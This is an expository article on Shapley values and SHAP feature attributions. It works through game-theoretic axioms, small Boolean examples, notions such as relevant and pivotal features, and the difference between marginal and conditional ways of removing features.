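# Do Shapley feature attributions show what a model's predictions and actions depend on?

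## The Shapley value and how it scores a model's inputs

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. It became a central concept of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together and how they might share the result. Researchers have since applied it to economic, political and other models, as Hart (2008) notes in *Shapley Value*.

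In machine learning, the players are the model's inputs, called features, and the proceeds are its output. Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant will probably repay a loan. The Shapley value splits that prediction into one number, called an attribution, for each feature, such as her income or her existing debts. Many users read the attributions as a list of what the prediction depended on, but how accurate that reading is depends on how the numbers are calculated.

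### Dividing a payoff

A cooperative game has a set N of n players and a characteristic function v, which assigns a payoff to every subset of the players. For a subset S, called a coalition, v(S) is what its members achieve together without the other players. By convention, the empty coalition achieves nothing, so v(∅) = 0. The definition puts few other constraints on v, so a player may lower a coalition's payoff by joining it.

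*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with 100 members, where a vote needs a simple majority to pass. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, and party C holds 2. A coalition's payoff is 1 if it can pass a vote and 0 if it can't. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can, because even C and one of the larger parties hold 51 seats together.

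To find the Shapley value, let the players join one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in payoff at the moment of joining. That change is the player's marginal contribution. The Shapley value of player i is the average of this credit over all n! orders:

φᵢ(v) = average over all orders of [ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) ], where B is the set of players who come before i.

Three parties can arrive in six orders. In each order, the first party has no majority, the second completes one, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. The party with 2 seats gets the same score as the parties with 49 because the payoff measures only whether a group of parties can pass a vote, and any two parties can, but no party can alone.

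Averaging over orders repeats a lot of work, because what a player adds depends on who is already there and not on the sequence in which they came. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, spell out the count. The members of S, and nobody else, come before player i in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orders: arrange S, place i, arrange the rest. Collecting equal terms gives the second form of the same formula, a weighted sum over subsets:

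φᵢ(v) = sum over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

With three players, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. Party C changes the result only when it joins A alone or B alone, so its Shapley value is again 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

### Four axioms and one rule

There are plenty of other ways to divide a payoff. The usual case for this one is that no other rule meets four conditions:

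- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), or to v(N) − v(∅) where the empty coalition has a payoff of its own. In machine learning the common name is completeness.
- Linearity: if a game is a weighted sum of two other games, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
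- Nullity: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Sarpong and Commey sketch the short proof of uniqueness. In a game worth 1 if everyone in some group T is present and 0 otherwise, nullity gives zero to the players outside T. Symmetry and efficiency then give each member of T an equal share, 1/|T|, so the axioms determine every player's share. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so by linearity the axioms determine the shares in every game. The parliament is the sum of three games, each worth 1 when a particular pair of parties is present, minus twice the game worth 1 only when all three are present. Party C belongs to two of the pairs, so its share is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3, or 1/3.

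All four axioms do some work. Beechey and colleagues describe nullity as a consequence of the other three, but that is a slip: splitting v(N) equally among all players satisfies the other three and pays players who contribute nothing. (Shapley's own list did have only three axioms. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry shows, his version of efficiency had nullity folded into it.)

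Without symmetry, some orders of arrival may count for more than others. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) restates Weber's theorem that the rules satisfying efficiency, linearity, nullity and a monotonicity condition are exactly those that average over orders under some probability distribution. If A always arrives first and B second, B gets the whole payoff. Dropping efficiency as well gives the wider family of probabilistic values, the subject of *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026). This family includes the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. In the parliament, it gives each party 1/2, which adds up to more than the whole payoff.

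Linearity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as fair, because it concerns sums of games that people may never play. Two results make this less of a problem. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms need only apply to games built from the given game's own subgames, rather than to every conceivable game. Young (1985) showed that a monotonicity condition can replace both linearity and nullity. Under this condition, if a player's marginal contributions are at least as large in one game as in another, that player's share must be at least as large too.

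There is also a practical argument for linearity. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a rule that keeps the other axioms but drops linearity, giving null players zero and splitting the total equally among the other players. For a linear model, this rule would give a feature with a huge coefficient the same score as one with a tiny coefficient.

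### Turning a prediction into a game

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, set out to explain single predictions of any type of classifier. Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed that this fails for the expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden, the other still makes the answer 1, so the method scores both at zero even though together they determine the answer.

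Their remedy was to hide every possible subset of features. The players of the game are the feature values of the input being explained. The payoff of a subset S is the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the others vary, minus the baseline, which is the model's average output when all features vary. Completeness then means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. How the hidden features should vary is a separate and important choice. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated all values as equally likely.

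A simple example is the function x1 OR x2, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose each input is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Three of the four equally likely input pairs give 1, so the baseline is 3/4.

Suppose an observer learns the values of the input (1,1) one at a time. If she learns x1 = 1 first, the output she expects rises from 3/4 to 1, and learning x2 = 1 afterwards adds nothing. In this order, x1 contributes 1/4 and x2 contributes 0. In the other order, the contributions are swapped. Each feature's score is its average contribution over the two orders, 1/8, and the two scores add up to 1/4, the difference between the baseline of 3/4 and the output of 1.

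At (1,0), if the observer learns x1 = 1 first, her expectation again rises from 3/4 to 1 and stays there, so x1 gets a credit of 1/4 and x2 gets 0. If she learns x2 = 0 first, the output then depends only on x1, so her expectation drops from 3/4 to 1/2 and x2 gets −1/4. Learning x1 = 1 then raises her expectation from 1/2 to 1, so x1 gets 1/2. Averaging the two orders gives x1 a score of (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3/8 and x2 a score of (0 − 1/4)/2 = −1/8. The scores again sum to 1/4.

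| Input (x1, x2) | Output | Expected output knowing only x1 | Expected output knowing only x2 | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/8 | 3/8 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −3/8 | −3/8 |

Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who worked through the (1,1) case, reached 1/8 slightly differently. Each value alone is worth 1/4, and the two together are also worth 1/4, so the interaction between them is 1/4 − (1/4 + 1/4) = −1/4. Half of this goes to each feature, which leaves each with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. For any number of features, a feature's Shapley value is its solo effect plus an equal share of every interaction it is part of.

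The scores describe the model, whether or not it has learned anything true. In one test, a decision tree and a random forest both classified the same animal as a bird. The tree's attributions were all on the feathers, while the forest's were spread over several features, including the two legs, the lack of teeth, the feathers and the lack of hair.

### SHAP

The 2010 method was not widely used at first. According to Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) in *shapr*, that changed when Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) with easy-to-use software in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A forerunner of SHAP, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), had already extended Štrumbelj's approach to try to unify a range of explanation methods.

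Lundberg and Lee started from the form of the explanation. They looked at methods that approximate a model near one input by a constant plus one number for each feature that is present:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, where each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent.

Six existing methods had this form, and three of them already used Shapley values. The others included LIME, which fits a small linear model to the outputs around one input, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee then required three properties. Local accuracy is the same as completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero attribution. Consistency is Young's monotonicity condition, which says that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whichever other features are present,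 its attribution must not fall. They proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties, so any method in the class that gives different numbers violates local accuracy or consistency.

The theorem needs an explicit symmetry condition. Young's result requires symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee took it to follow from consistency. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) shows with a counterexample that it does not. Suppose a rule removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the drop in output that its removal causes. If the output is 3 with both of two features present, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, the feature removed first gets 2 and the other gets 1, although the two are interchangeable. This rule violates symmetry but has all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties. The paper adds the symmetry condition, tidies some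 of the other definitions and the formula, and proves the uniqueness theorem in full. This changes little for users of SHAP, since the Shapley values satisfy symmetry anyway.

Lundberg and Lee defined the characteristic function as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. To compute it, they mostly assumed that the features are independent, which matters a good deal when they aren't. In a linear model with independent features, the attribution of feature i is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. A feature with weight 2, an average of 3 and a current value of 5 gets a score of 4, while a feature at its average gets 0 regardless of its weight.

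### What uniqueness leaves open

The axioms determine a unique way to divide the payoff of a given game, but neither they nor the model determines which game to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) list several methods that all compute Shapley values for the same kind of prediction but get very different answers, because each defines its characteristic function differently. They therefore consider the uniqueness result "meaningless" as an argument for any one of the methods. That is a little harsh, since the theorem still rules out other divisions once a game is chosen, but the theorem can't be a reason to prefer one Shapley-based method to another.

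In an example from Sarpong and Commey, changing the baseline changes the scores. The model multiplies its two inputs, x1 and x2, and the output to be explained is 1, at the input (1,1). If missing features are filled in with zeros, the baseline is (0,0) and each feature scores 1/2. If the baseline is (1,0) instead, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the output with its value when both inputs are zero, and the second with its value when only x2 is zero.

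Even after the game is chosen, the Shapley values leave out most of the information in it. A game with three players has seven payoffs but only three Shapley values, and a game with twenty players has more than a million payoffs but only twenty Shapley values. Very different games must therefore share the same scores. If the parliament changed its rules so that every vote needed all three parties, each party would still score 1/3, although no two parties could pass anything on their own. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that any game with three or more players can be altered so that every Shapley value stays the same but a different order of adding the players builds up the payoff fastest. The paper attributes this to the Shapley value's linearity.

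The same loss of information occurs in machine learning. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* gives the example of a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output is zero as long as any feature is missing, so the last feature added is credited with the entire output, whichever feature it is. Every feature therefore scores exactly 1/d of the output, regardless of its value. If two such features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and both score 1/2.

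### Computing the scores

The exact formula needs the payoff of every subset of features, and d features have 2^d subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and thirty have over a billion, and each payoff is typically an average over many runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, most software estimates the scores in one of two main ways.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated Shapley values by sampling random orders of the features. To score feature i, they drew a random order and a random input y, replaced y's values with the explained input's values for every feature before i in the order, and ran the model. They then replaced feature i's value as well, ran the model again, and recorded the change in output. The average change over many such samples converges on the Shapley value of feature i. By their worst-case calculation, about 65,000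 samples per feature bring 99% of the estimates to within 0.01 of the true score for a model whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and this number does not grow with the number of features. On their small synthetic data sets, about a thousand samples gave fairly low errors.

The other way is regression. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP treats each subset as a data point and fits the additive formula g to the payoffs by weighted least squares. A subset of s features out of d has the weight (d − 1) / [C(d,s) · s · (d − s)], where C(d,s) is the number of subsets of that size. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, so the fit must match the baseline and the prediction exactly. With these weights, the best-fitting coefficients are the Shapley values.

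The OR function at (1,0) is small enough to check by hand. Relative to the baseline, x1 alone is worth +1/4 and x2 alone is worth −1/4. These values add up to 0, but the two scores must add up to 1/4. Because the two subsets have equal weight, least squares adds 1/8 to each value, giving scores of 3/8 for x1 and −1/8 for x2.

With many features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a random sample of subsets, and the way they are sampled strongly affects how many are needed. In experiments by Jullum and colleagues, drawing each subset together with its complement and correcting the weights for the sampling matched the accuracy of the standard version with 5% to 50% as many subsets. TreeSHAP, a later algorithm for models made of decision trees, doesn't need to sample. It uses the trees' branching structure to compute exact scores in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the trees.

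## What it means for an output to depend on a feature

Someone who asks whether a prediction depends on a feature could be asking at least five different things. Take a model f and an input x whose output needs explaining. A feature may be:

- Used: somewhere among the possible inputs, two that differ only in this feature have different outputs.
- Pivotal at x: changing this feature alone, to some other value it can take, changes the output.
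- Relevant at x: the feature belongs to a minimal sufficient set. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their values in x guarantees the output f(x), whatever values the others take. It is minimal if removing any one feature destroys the guarantee.
- Informative at x: learning the feature's value changes the expected output. In symbols, E[f(X) | Xᵢ = xᵢ] ≠ E[f(X)], where X is a random input from some population.
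- Causal: an intervention that sets the feature to a different value in the world changes the probabilities of the real outcome, such as whether a borrower repays.

Whether a feature is used, pivotal or relevant depends on the model and the values its inputs can take. Whether it is informative also depends on the population, and whether it is causal depends on the part of the world that the model is meant to predict.

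These terms come from several fields. "Pivotal" is standard in the study of functions with two-valued inputs. *On the Analysis of Boolean Functions and Fourier-Entropy-Influence Conjecture* (2023) defines a feature's influence as the probability that it is pivotal at a random input. Researchers who use logic to explain models call minimal sufficient sets "abductive explanations", and *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives "sufficient reasons" as another name.

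### From pivotal to relevant to used

Every pivotal feature is relevant. If changing feature i alone can change the output, then fixing all the other features doesn't guarantee the output, so every sufficient set must contain i. The set of all features is sufficient, and we can remove features from it one at a time until removing any other would lose the guarantee. This leaves a minimal sufficient set, which must contain i.

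*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) shows that a feature belongs to every minimal sufficient set if and only if changing it alone can alter the output. A pivotal feature is therefore in all of these sets, whereas a relevant feature only has to be in one.

Every relevant feature is used. Suppose a minimal sufficient set M contains feature i. The rest of M doesn't guarantee the output, so some input z agrees with x on the rest of M but has a different output. Changing feature i in z to its value in x gives a new input that agrees with x on all of M, so its output is f(x). This input and z differ only in feature i and have different outputs, so the model uses feature i.

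Neither implication can be reversed, as the function x1 OR x2 shows. At (1,1), either value guarantees the output by itself, so {x1} and {x2} are both minimal sufficient sets and both features are relevant. Neither is pivotal, because the output stays at 1 if only one of them changes. At (1,0), the only minimal sufficient set is {x1}, so x2 is irrelevant there. The function still uses x2, because changing it at (0,0) changes the output from 0 to 1.

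### Overdetermination

Philosophers of causation call cases like (1,1) overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes David Lewis's 1973 theory, in which one actual event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. When several assassins shoot a victim at once and each shot alone would have killed, the death depends on no single shot. Lewis held that dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation. He didn't base this on overdetermination, because he thought people have no clear judgements about such cases. Many other authors do count them as counterexamples to the claim that causation requires dependence, as Hitchcock (2007) notes. In John Mackie's account from the 1960s, a cause is typically a necessary part of some sufficient condition, which is much the same form as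 relevance.

A feature's influence can also be graded between pivotal and irrelevant. *A Unifying Formal Approach to Importance Values in Boolean Functions* (Harder, Jantsch and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature's responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features that one must flip, without changing the output, before flipping this feature changes it. At (1,1), each feature of the OR function has a responsibility of 1/2. At (1,0), x1 has a responsibility of 1 and x2 has a responsibility of 0.

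Lewis based his argument on preemption instead. Two assassins take aim, A shoots the victim, and B holds his fire when he sees A pull her trigger. If A had not taken aim, B would have shot the victim. If x1 and x2 are 1 when A and B take aim, the death is again x1 OR x2 at (1,1), yet A's aim caused the death and B's did not. Lewis distinguished the two by the chain of events between aim and death, such as the flight of A's bullet.

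A computer program can have the same asymmetry. It may check x1, find a 1, and return 1 without reading x2. Its outputs match those of a program that reads both, so any score calculated only from inputs and outputs, including a Shapley score, is the same for both programs.

### What would have to change

A minimal sufficient set explains why the model gave this output, while a contrastive explanation explains why it didn't give another. A contrastive explanation is a set of features such that changing their values, with all other features held fixed, can change the output, but changing only some of them cannot. A pivotal feature is a contrastive explanation by itself. For OR at (1,1), the only contrastive explanation is {x1, x2}.

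*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation. Likewise, the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every minimal sufficient set, so each kind determines the other. This is because a set guarantees an output only if it blocks every way of changing it, and holding one feature of a contrastive explanation fixed blocks that way of changing the output.

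Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, x1 and x4 are both 1, or x3 and x4 are both 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. At (0,1,0,0) the output is 0, and the two minimal ways to change it are to flip x1 or to flip x3 and x4 together. To guarantee the 0, we must therefore hold x1 and either x3 or x4 fixed, so the minimal sufficient sets are {x1, x3} and {x1, x4}.

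| Feature | Used by the model | Relevant at (0,1,0,0) | Pivotal at (0,1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | yes | yes | yes |
| x2 | yes | no | no |
| x3 | yes | yes | no |
| x4 | yes | yes | no |

The duality implies that a feature is in some minimal sufficient set if and only if it is in some contrastive explanation, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states in a proposition. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to guarantee the output or to change it. *Explainability is Not a Game* concludes that such a feature is "absolutely unimportant for the prediction".

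That seems too strong. In the example, flipping x1 changes the output only because x2 is 1. So although x2 has no role in guaranteeing the 0, its value affects how easily the output could become 1.

Relevance also has no degrees, and Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, consider it too coarse for ranking features. It is not very informative for models with numerical outputs unless one ignores small changes. In a linear model with no zero weights, every feature is pivotal everywhere, because any change to it changes the output, if only slightly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, therefore treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen threshold.

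The guarantee must also hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show that ignoring constraints between features can greatly increase the number of superfluous explanations. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the predicted class, while a single fast check decides whether a feature is pivotal.

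### Information and causes

A feature can be informative about a model's output without being used by the model, or used without being informative on its own. XOR, for example, outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, changing either one always changes the output, yet learning either one alone leaves the expected output at 1/2. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give both this example and the opposite one, in which the outcome equals x1 and x2 is a slightly noisy copy of x1. A model that outputs x1 never uses x2, but anyone who learns x2 can guess the output well.

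Whether a feature is informative also depends on what one already knows. In the XOR case, a feature that is uninformative alone determines the output once the other is known, while the noisy copy becomes uninformative once x1 is known. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives another example, a model that outputs the average of two features that are always equal in the data. The model uses both features, but either one is uninformative to someone who knows the other.

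A feature can be used, pivotal, relevant and informative without causing the outcome. Fever helps predict an infection because the infection causes the fever, and cooling the patient doesn't remove the infection. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model can exploit an association equally well whether the feature causes the outcome, the outcome causes the feature, or something else causes both. Attribution methods applied to the finished model can't distinguish these cases. Conversely, if X affects Y only through M, then X is a cause of Y but adds nothing to a prediction that already uses M.

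Sarpong and Commey report that published applied papers claim, for example, that one feature is more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon". No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong further assumptions about how the data arose.

### Which question needs which notion

Someone debugging a model may first want to know whether it uses a feature it should ignore, such as a patient's record number. They can then use the minimal sufficient sets for a particular wrong output to see which combinations of values were enough to produce it.

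Recourse is what a person could do to get a different decision. A rejected loan applicant needs to know which features are pivotal or, if none is, which contrastive explanations exist. These explanations allow a feature to take any value in its range, so some will involve changes she can't make, such as becoming younger. If she also wants to become more likely to repay, she needs to know what causes repayment.

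For an audit, the right notion depends on the rule the auditor is enforcing. A ban on using a protected attribute such as sex concerns whether the model uses it. Huang and colleagues asked whether a sensitive feature can occur in some explanation of an individual decision, which is a question of relevance. Raskutti and colleagues show that several common fairness criteria correspond to different notions of dependence. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, so a model that never uses the attribute can still fail through features correlated with it. Counterfactual fairness is causal and requires that intervening on the attribute not change the distribution of predictions.

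Scientists usually use a model to learn about the real outcome. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. She may ask which ones are associated with a disease, or whether one of them is still worth measuring given all the others, and no single importance score can answer both questions. If she wants to know what to treat, she needs causal effects. *FADO* (2026) tries to estimate these with a neural network trained on simulated data whose true intervention effects are known.

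A model can also use features unrelated to the outcome, which can mislead a scientist. In another example from Ewald and colleagues, x1 and x2 are always equal, the outcome is unrelated to either, and the model outputs x1 − x2, which is always zero on real data. Shuffling the values of x1 breaks this equality and raises the average squared error from 1 to 3. Permutation importance, a common method that measures this rise, gives x1 a score of 2.

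### What a Shapley score could track

A Shapley score for a prediction is the average change in expected output from learning a feature's value, so it is closest to a measure of information. The average covers every set of other features that might already be known, so it includes information that the feature provides only in combination with others. For XOR at (1,0), each feature scores 1/4, all of it from the order in which the other feature is learned first.

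The scores therefore change with the population, even when the model and the input stay the same. If each input of the OR function is 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, each feature's score at (1,1) falls from 1/8 to 1/200. Both features are still relevant and neither is pivotal. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) treats feature importance as a property of the model together with a population, a rule for evaluating subsets and a scale for the payoff.

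Whether a feature's Shapley score is zero doesn't show whether the feature is relevant. At (1,0), x2 is irrelevant but scores −1/8, and in some decision trees a relevant feature scores zero.

Shapley scores are more closely tied to whether the model uses a feature, at least in their marginal version, which fills in missing features from their overall distribution and ignores the values of the known ones. In this version, adding an unused feature never changes the payoff, so the feature always scores zero. The conditional version, which fills in missing features from their distribution given the known ones, can give an unused feature a nonzero score because that feature can be informative about one that the model uses.

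Even in the marginal version, a zero score doesn't show that a feature is unused. In a linear model, a feature at its average scores zero whatever its weight, and in other models positive and negative contributions can cancel. A feature isn't necessarily safe to discard even if it scores zero at every input in the data, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Their data lie on a ring in the plane, and the function clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's score is zero everywhere on the ring. This is possible because the marginal version also runs the model on combinations of values off the ring, where the function can take whatever values make the contributions cancel. They constructed the function with a linear program, so the example doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

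Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently, compute the scores on the shuffled data and average their absolute values. This works because if a feature's scores are zero at every combination of the values that the features take individually, including combinations absent from the data, the model doesn't use the feature on any of those combinations. A small average therefore limits how much discarding the feature can matter. A large average is harder to interpret, because the model may use the feature only on combinations that never occur. For example, both features of the model that outputs x1 − x2 would get substantial scores in this test, although its output never varies on real data.

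## Removing a feature: marginal and conditional versions

A characteristic function must give a payoff to every subset of features, but most trained models have no output for an incomplete input. A credit model that takes income, debts and age needs all three values, so "the prediction without age" has no meaning until someone decides how to fill in the missing age. An agent's policy has the same problem because it needs a complete state. The way missing values are filled in determines whether a feature that the model never reads can get a nonzero attribution.

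### Three ways to fill in missing features

Let x be the input to explain and S the set of known features. Write f(x_S, z) for the model's output when the known features keep their values from x and the missing ones take the values z. The three main versions are:

- Single reference: v(S) = f(x_S, r), where r holds the missing features' values in one chosen reference input.
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z)], where Z holds the missing features' values in a random member of the population.
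- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z) | X_S = x_S], where the random member must also share the known values.

In a table of data, the marginal version uses every row and overwrites the known columns with the values from x. The conditional version uses only the rows that already match x in those columns. If the features are independent, the two versions give the same scores, because the known features carry no information about the missing ones. Sundararajan and Najmi also show that a marginal score is the average of single-reference scores over references drawn from the population.

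Some methods draw each missing feature separately, which breaks the links among the missing features as well. This can even change the baseline. If two inputs are fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, that always agree and the model multiplies them, the baseline is 1/2 in the marginal version but 1/4 when the two values come from separate draws.

A very simple model shows the main difference. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, so the model returns its first input and ignores the second. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two agree 90% of the time. We want to explain the model's output at (1, 1).

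| Version | Nothing known | Only x1 known | Only x2 known | Both known | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Single reference (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The marginal and conditional versions differ only in the expected output when x2 alone is known. The marginal version ignores the link between the inputs, so the expected output is 0.5. In the conditional version it is 0.9, because x1 is 1 in 90% of cases where x2 is 1. In this version, x2 gets 0.4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.2. The score of x1 is the average of 0.5 and 0.1, which is 0.3.

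If the inputs agree with probability q, x2's conditional score at (1,1) is (q − 0.5)/2, which grows from zero for independent inputs to 1/4 for a perfect copy. The score can also be negative. At (1,0), with 90% agreement, x1 scores 0.7 and x2 scores −0.2.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, worked through the perfect copy and considered its score of 1/4 a flaw in the conditional version. Their argument is causal, but it concerns only the program and not the world outside it. Whatever causes a person's income or age, the numbers entered into a model cause its output. To measure the effect of some inputs, one sets them to chosen values and leaves the rest as they were. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks an intervention, this gives

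E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, Z)],

which is the marginal payoff. Merely observing that x1 = 1 would also change what one expects x2 to be, and so would mix the effects of the two.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional payoff and used the marginal payoff as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal payoff was the right quantity, and they warned other researchers against trying to bring it closer to the conditional one.

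The nullity axiom applies to the game, not the model, so a feature the model never reads can still get credit. In the conditional game, x2 raises the payoff from 0.5 to 0.9, so it isn't a null player. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state a separate axiom for the model, that a feature it never references must score zero. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional version also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores some feature could see such a score and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

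They also report that conditional scores violate linearity, but this is less convincing. Their example treats only one feature as a player when scoring each part of a model, but treats two features as players when scoring the sum of the parts. Linearity holds if both features are players throughout.

The example does show how much conditional scores depend on the list of players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* examines what happens when a redundant feature is added to the list. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1, and the two are independent fair coin flips that both came up 1. Each scores 3/8. If the list also includes C, a perfect copy of B, the paper's formulas give A a score of 5/12 and B and C scores of 1/6 each. A's score rises, and B and C together score less than B did alone, although the predictions are the same. In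 the marginal version, adding a copy that the model doesn't read leaves the other scores unchanged.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, observed a similar effect in US health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then calculated attributions with body mass index included as a feature, although the model did not use it. The conditional version gave body mass index credit, and the other features became relatively less important.

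Conditional scores are also hard to compute, since they require the distribution of the missing features for each of the 2^d subsets. Averaging over matching rows fails when values rarely repeat. If a patient shares no exact value with any other patient, any one feature identifies that patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give body mass index, which the model uses, the same score as sex, which it doesn't use.

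Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, avoid exact matching by either fitting a standard distribution, such as the multivariate normal, to the data or giving more weight to rows closer to the explained input. The package that Jullum and colleagues describe can also train a regression model to predict the output from the known features. Each of these methods adds a second statistical model, and its errors affect the scores.

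### Running the model on impossible inputs

The marginal version is much easier to compute because it combines values from different rows, but some of the combinations may be impossible. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of data on age and driving licences, where mixing rows can produce licensed drivers under 16. Kumar and colleagues consider a data set whose third feature is the product of the first two. Almost every mixture breaks this rule, so the training data contains nothing like it, and there is little reason to trust the model's output.

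In simulations by both sides, each side's preferred version did better by that side's own measure. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and measured error against each feature's weight times its deviation from its average, which is exactly the marginal score for a linear model. Aas and colleagues measured error against the exact conditional scores. In their test with ten skewed, correlated features, Kernel SHAP, which computes marginal scores, had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method. Each test measures how closely a method approximates one definition, so neither can establish which definition is right.

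The choice between the marginal and conditional versions matters. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP, which uses the marginal version.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, ran a fairer test, in which the way they generated the data determined the right answer. Each data point had 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five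 features.

The marginal scores failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional scores failed far less often. The marginal version fails because mixing rows creates new outliers. If the last 15 features are close to 0 and the first five come from a random row, those five will be close to 1 about half the time. The model then classifies the mixed row as an outlier, even though the real outlier's first five values have been replaced.

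Marginal scores can also differ between models that give the same prediction for every real input. Suppose two inputs always agree, and one model returns x1 while another returns x2. At (1,1), the marginal version gives all the credit to x1 in the first model and all of it to x2 in the second. The conditional version gives each feature 1/4 in both. Frye and colleagues point out that developers can use this property of marginal scores to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature.

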